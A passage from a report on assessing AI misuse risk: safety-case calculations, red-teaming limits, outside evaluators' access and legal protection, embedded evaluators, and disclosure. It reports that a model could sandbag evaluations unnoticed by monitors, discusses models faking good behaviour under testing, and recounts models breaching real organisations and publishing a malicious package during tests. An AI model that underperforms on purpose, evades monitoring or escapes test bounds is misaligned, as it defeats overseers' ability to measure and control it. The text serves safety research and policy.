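The example also shows a flaw in the formula, which is based on the assumption that attackers keep using a model that slows them down. A real attacker would stop using it. If every hour of useful work required three hours of evasion, the formula would give the result that the safeguarded model saves 30 lives a year compared with no model at all. The developer should never let the estimated success rate with the model fall below the rate without it.

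### Where the argument could fail

The number of attempts is the hardest input to check, as it was in Righetti's estimate of biological risk. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model does not change this number. If the model encouraged five more people a year to try, the added deaths in the example would double to 100, even if no one's chance of success changed.

A red team may also be less capable than the attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying bonuses for success, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. They compare these testers with individual novices, who would probably be less skilled. But a novice could use a jailbreak published by someone more skilled, so the red team has to keep searching after release. The safety case considers only novice attackers,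 so it has to show separately that the model gives little help to trained biologists.

Attackers can combine several models, but each developer's safety case covers only its own. If five developers each keep their model's added harm to 100 deaths a year, the total could reach 500. It could be higher if one model is good at planning and another at solving practical problems. In the method of Clymer and colleagues, testers may use other models to get past the safeguards, but they get credit only for what the tested model tells them. No single company can solve this problem, which is another argument for common thresholds.

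Inability cases are especially vulnerable to models that recognise tests, because their main evidence is a low score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to do this, so the result shows that monitoring might miss deliberate underperformance, but not that Astra would underperform on its own. To account for this problem, OpenAI's framework lets the company use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

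A model that refuses testers and then helps attackers would undermine an argument based on safeguards in a different way. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons not to expect this: a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices make weapons, and models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass testing. The Astra result weakens the second reason but not the first.

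Rare catastrophes can account for most of the average damage. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks kill 1,000 people each, but one starts a pandemic that kills ten million. The average rises from 1,000 to about 11,000 deaths per success, and the added harm in the example rises from 50 to roughly 550 deaths a year. At 0.1 successes a year, it would take about 10,000 years to observe 1,000 successes, so a developer cannot learn from experience whether this possibility is real.

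### Why make the assumptions explicit?

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none, and that developers can choose inputs that overstate the risk. Stating the assumptions also lets other people challenge them. In the example, a critic who expects 30 attempts a year instead of 10 can calculate that the AI model would add 150 deaths and exceed the limit. The developer then has to defend its figure, find better data or strengthen the safeguards.

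OpenAI's published reasons for releasing Astra are harder to challenge in this way. The company believes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a refusal rate does not show how many hours attackers would need to get past the whole system, or how many would give up, because attackers can retry, and classifiers or account bans may stop them even when the model does not refuse.

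Making cautious assumptions at every step can also produce a misleading estimate. If the developer in the example doubles both the number of attempts and the deaths per success, and halves the time needed to evade the safeguards, the estimate rises from 50 added deaths to about 573. None of these changes is extreme, but together they could lead a developer to restrict a model that adds little risk. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this cautious would be "crying wolf". A developer can reduce the problem by publishing its best estimate beside the cautious one, so readers can see how much of the difference comes from each assumption.

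## Access, legal protection and safe conduct for outside researchers

To check OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra, an outsider would need to question the model with its safeguards switched off, read the company's test records and talk to the people who ran the tests. They would also want assurance that the company would not ban or sue them for trying. Few outsiders have all of this access and protection. The terms of access changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies.

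### What each level of access permits

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next token. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

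The table adds access to documents and staff, and matches each level to the research designs described so far.

| Access | Designs it permits |
|---|---|
| Public product, safeguards on | Persuasion and phishing experiments, studies of people using an assistant, jailbreak tests |
| Queries to a version with safeguards off | Benchmarks and agent tests that measure full ability, uplift trials like Active Site's |
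| Partial view of internals (grey-box) | More precise benchmarks, tests of probes, some checks for sandbagging |
| Retraining and full internals (white-box) | Worst-case tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, tests of whether safeguards survive alteration |
| Internal documents and records | Reviews of a safety case, checks on the figures in a threat report |
| Employee-like presence | Investigations of incidents, checks that the safeguards on paper are the ones running |

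Access to a version of a model without refusals or classifiers is still black-box access if the evaluator sees only its output. For research on misuse, removing the safeguards is often more useful than seeing the internals, because refusals keep the evaluator from seeing what the model could otherwise answer. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits can prevent ordinary customers from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

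Grey-box access to a model's output probabilities can save a lot of sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the output needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, while one who can read the probabilities can find it with a single request. The probabilities help much less with long answers, such as laboratory plans, because a model can word the same advice in so many ways.

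Outside researchers can be short of time as well as access. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest period in the taxonomy is anything over 20 business days, or four weeks, while the Active Site trial lasted eight weeks. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. In that time, three people reading eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files. Mother Jones reports that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents have worse judgement than human researchers.

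Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they consider suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for very large jumps in ability or when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

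### Audits and the risks of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions, whereas access levels describe what evaluators receive. At AAL-1, which the paper equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

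Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels unworkable for now. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk, including misuse. They also prefer to examine whole companies, which suits misuse well because account checks, monitoring and enforcement are not part of the model. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, another non-profit that evaluates models, and these organisations would probably gain work if auditing became standard.

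More access also creates more ways for something to go wrong. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to carry out a cyberattack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, group such dangers into seven categories for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank:

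- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists when it should have ended

The framework's matrix compares risks across six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and gives each risk an indicative severity. The framework then assigns countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. This helps match safeguards to the risks of each type of access. A university team that only sends queries cannot copy the model's parameters, but someone could steal the team's password, so it needs secure accounts more than a guarded reading room. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed, some of them from frontier AI companies. The framework does not cover open models or access by government regulators.

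The two taxonomies also use the same words differently. Hurel and colleagues include the training data and development documents in white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put them in a separate category called information. An evaluator who reports "white-box access" should therefore list what that access included.

### Legal exposure and safe harbours

Testing a public product's safeguards usually breaks its terms of service, which typically forbid bypassing protective measures. The company may then close the account, perhaps automatically, because a researcher's requests look like an attacker's. A ban partway through a study can also bias the results, because the remaining requests go unanswered.

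Researchers also risk prosecution under laws against hacking. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both depend on whether a person had authorisation, and both were written decades before today's AI chatbots. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people who already have access do not break the American law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This helps a paying customer who tests a jailbreak, but it is less clear that it helps someone who opens a new account after a ban.

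Section 1201 of the US copyright statute is another worry for researchers because it forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study AI models, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. The Office reasoned that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption would not remove them.

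*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asked AI companies for two commitments: a legal one not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical one not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that banned researchers should have a transparent way to appeal.

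OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard commitment called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith testing as authorised, agree not to sue over it, relax conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The commitment covers only systems the company owns or controls.

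Governments have done less to protect researchers. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and asking a model about pathogens may not count as security research. In December 2025, Portugal exempted security research from punishment under its cybercrime law, under strict conditions that include prompt reporting.

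Attackers could claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour needs conditions that attackers would be unwilling to meet, such as giving their names and reporting what they find. Brundage and colleagues want protection to depend on following established best practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody is responsible.

### What the EU Code of Practice expects

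Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, signatories are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, as well as doing their own tests. There are some exceptions, such as for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the Code does not specify what each involves. They match the three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, and under it a developer could meet the "best practice" standard with only black-box access and minimal information.

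Signatories to the Code are expected to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms resemble the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, but they protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted. Thirty business days is also a long time for products that change so quickly.

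### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing independent evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access". Both companies later signed a White House accord that commits them to independent assessment.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation itself, although it says the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. It argues that neither source exists yet.

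A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what it wants from evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the companies they evaluate and do not depend on them financially or operationally. Accenture is a doubtful fit because it has the largest deployment of Claude Code of any Anthropic customer and Anthropic is paying for its work. These ties give Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, though they do not make its findings wrong.

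In October, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR is in the third, and six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

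Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Press accounts differ on METR's access to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. NDTV reports that this material remains off limits to METR. According to UA.News, Anthropic can have it removed from METR's reports, which suggests that METR may see it and take it into account but cannot publish it.

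METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how these terms work in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument.

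METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But Anthropic has more power over METR than a bank has over its inspectors, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or send the inspectors home.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

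Transluce's terms with OpenAI are unusually detailed. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions. The team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, even though internal models drove most of the July intrusion. An unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the full findings.

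Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The confirmation rule should keep rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it is a weak protection for an employee who knows of a problem that left no written trace, since the company would have to confirm its own failing.

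Critics focused on contact with staff. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argued that interviews help researchers find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to walk it back quietly.

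OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects more broadly that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators examine and sets different terms for each of them. The objection is strongest for Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and weaker for Apollo and Transluce, which can tell the public what OpenAI withheld. Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices and welcomes the pilots, but agrees that they fall short of what Altman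 promised.

The complaint about differing terms also applies to METR, which has employee-like access at Anthropic and a narrower task at OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR's reports on the two companies may therefore not reflect equally close examination.

### Misuse or misalignment?

Most of this new access concerns misalignment. The classification in the last column is approximate.

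| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | How far AI speeds up AI research (first report) | Neither directly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Misuse |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards | Both |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could work covertly against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Misalignment |
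| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring for it | Misalignment |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Misalignment |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Misalignment |

SecureBio, the only evaluator in the table that works purely on misuse, is in Anthropic's lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. Until then, readers cannot tell whether SecureBio would have published something Anthropic disliked.

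The imbalance partly reflects the year's events, since the July intrusion made misalignment the urgent question. The two kinds of research also need different access. A specialist can learn much of what a model could do for a malicious user by questioning a version without safeguards for a few weeks, and companies have allowed this for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists hacking tests and the feasibility of planning laboratory work among the outside assessments of GPT-5. But an evaluator needs training records and unreleased versions to find out whether training taught a model to deceive. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies had already supplied their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw written reasoning.

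Some questions about misuse can only be answered with a company's internal records. Researchers would have to see case files to check a figure such as the 80–90% share of operations attributed to AI in the GTG-1002 campaign, and read a sample of accounts to measure how much misuse goes undetected. If even METR cannot see customer data, the deepest access Anthropic gives outsiders is not enough for either task. Privacy is a good reason for that limit, but a company could still have a small vetted team review a sample of conversations with the names removed and publish only the totals.

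### When a test causes harm

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the incidents dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious package from Mythos 5 on PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python code, ran on 15 systems.

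A test had harmed people who had no part in it, and ordinary ethics review is badly suited to preventing such harm. University ethics boards protect the people a study recruits, such as the volunteers who received phishing emails, but a study of an agent attacking a simulated network recruits no one. American federal rules also tell boards not to treat the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. Research on dangerous abilities therefore needs a second kind of review, by someone who understands networks or pathogens and considers who else could get hurt.

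For agent tests, the first safeguard is isolation. The network should block outside connections by default, and the researchers should confirm that the block works before the runs begin. Telling the agent to stay within the test is not enough, because it may misread or ignore the instruction, and rare failures add up. If one run in 10,000 reached an outside system, a laboratory that made 100,000 runs would expect ten such incidents. The researchers also need someone with the authority to stop a test, and records good enough to trace what an agent accessed, so that they can warn any victims quickly.

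An outside researcher would be in a worse legal position than Anthropic after such an accident. A developer can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on anyone else's, so HackerOne's safe harbour would not cover a break-in at a third company. A university may also have no budget for the damage. Companies face legal consequences too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

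### Handling and disclosing hazardous results

A successful test of misuse can produce something dangerous, such as working attack code or a correct answer about a pathogen. Charnock et al. and Hurel et al. borrow their precautions from established security practice: give people only the information their role requires, divide sensitive duties among several people, and end access when the work ends. In a biology test, for example, the specialist who grades the answers has to read them, but the statistician needs only the marks. Researchers can also decide beforehand when to stop, because once a model has answered enough questions to show that a safeguard fails, more answers increase the hazard and add little evidence.

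Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. This works well for a jailbreak of one hosted model. It is harder when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the researcher has to warn all of them and wait for the slowest repair before it is safe to publish the details. With an open-weight model, waiting may protect nobody, so the researcher has to decide whether to publish the method at all.

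Researchers can often publish the score, the kind of task, the budget and the number of attempts while withholding the questions and the successful answers. Readers can then judge the strength of the evidence without getting instructions for misuse. As with private question sets, readers cannot repeat the test, but a second team working under the same confidentiality rules can. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full version of the findings to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

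Companies redact reports to protect trade secrets as well as the public, and readers cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph why the text was removed. Evaluators should therefore give the reason for each redaction and say whether the missing material affected their conclusions. This can be difficult. For example, METR found that it could not describe certain redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to withhold.

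Standards for reporting are new. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics being studied. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. For tests of chemical and biological risk, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, covers what a report should disclose about the test itself, such as how the researchers drew out the model's abilities and how well people did on the same questions. Readers need both kinds of information because the strength of a result depends on the quality of the test as well as the access and time the company allowed.

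Reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A report that a classifier withstood 1,000 hours of attack would then give the classifier's version, so readers would know to stop relying on the report once the company replaced that version.
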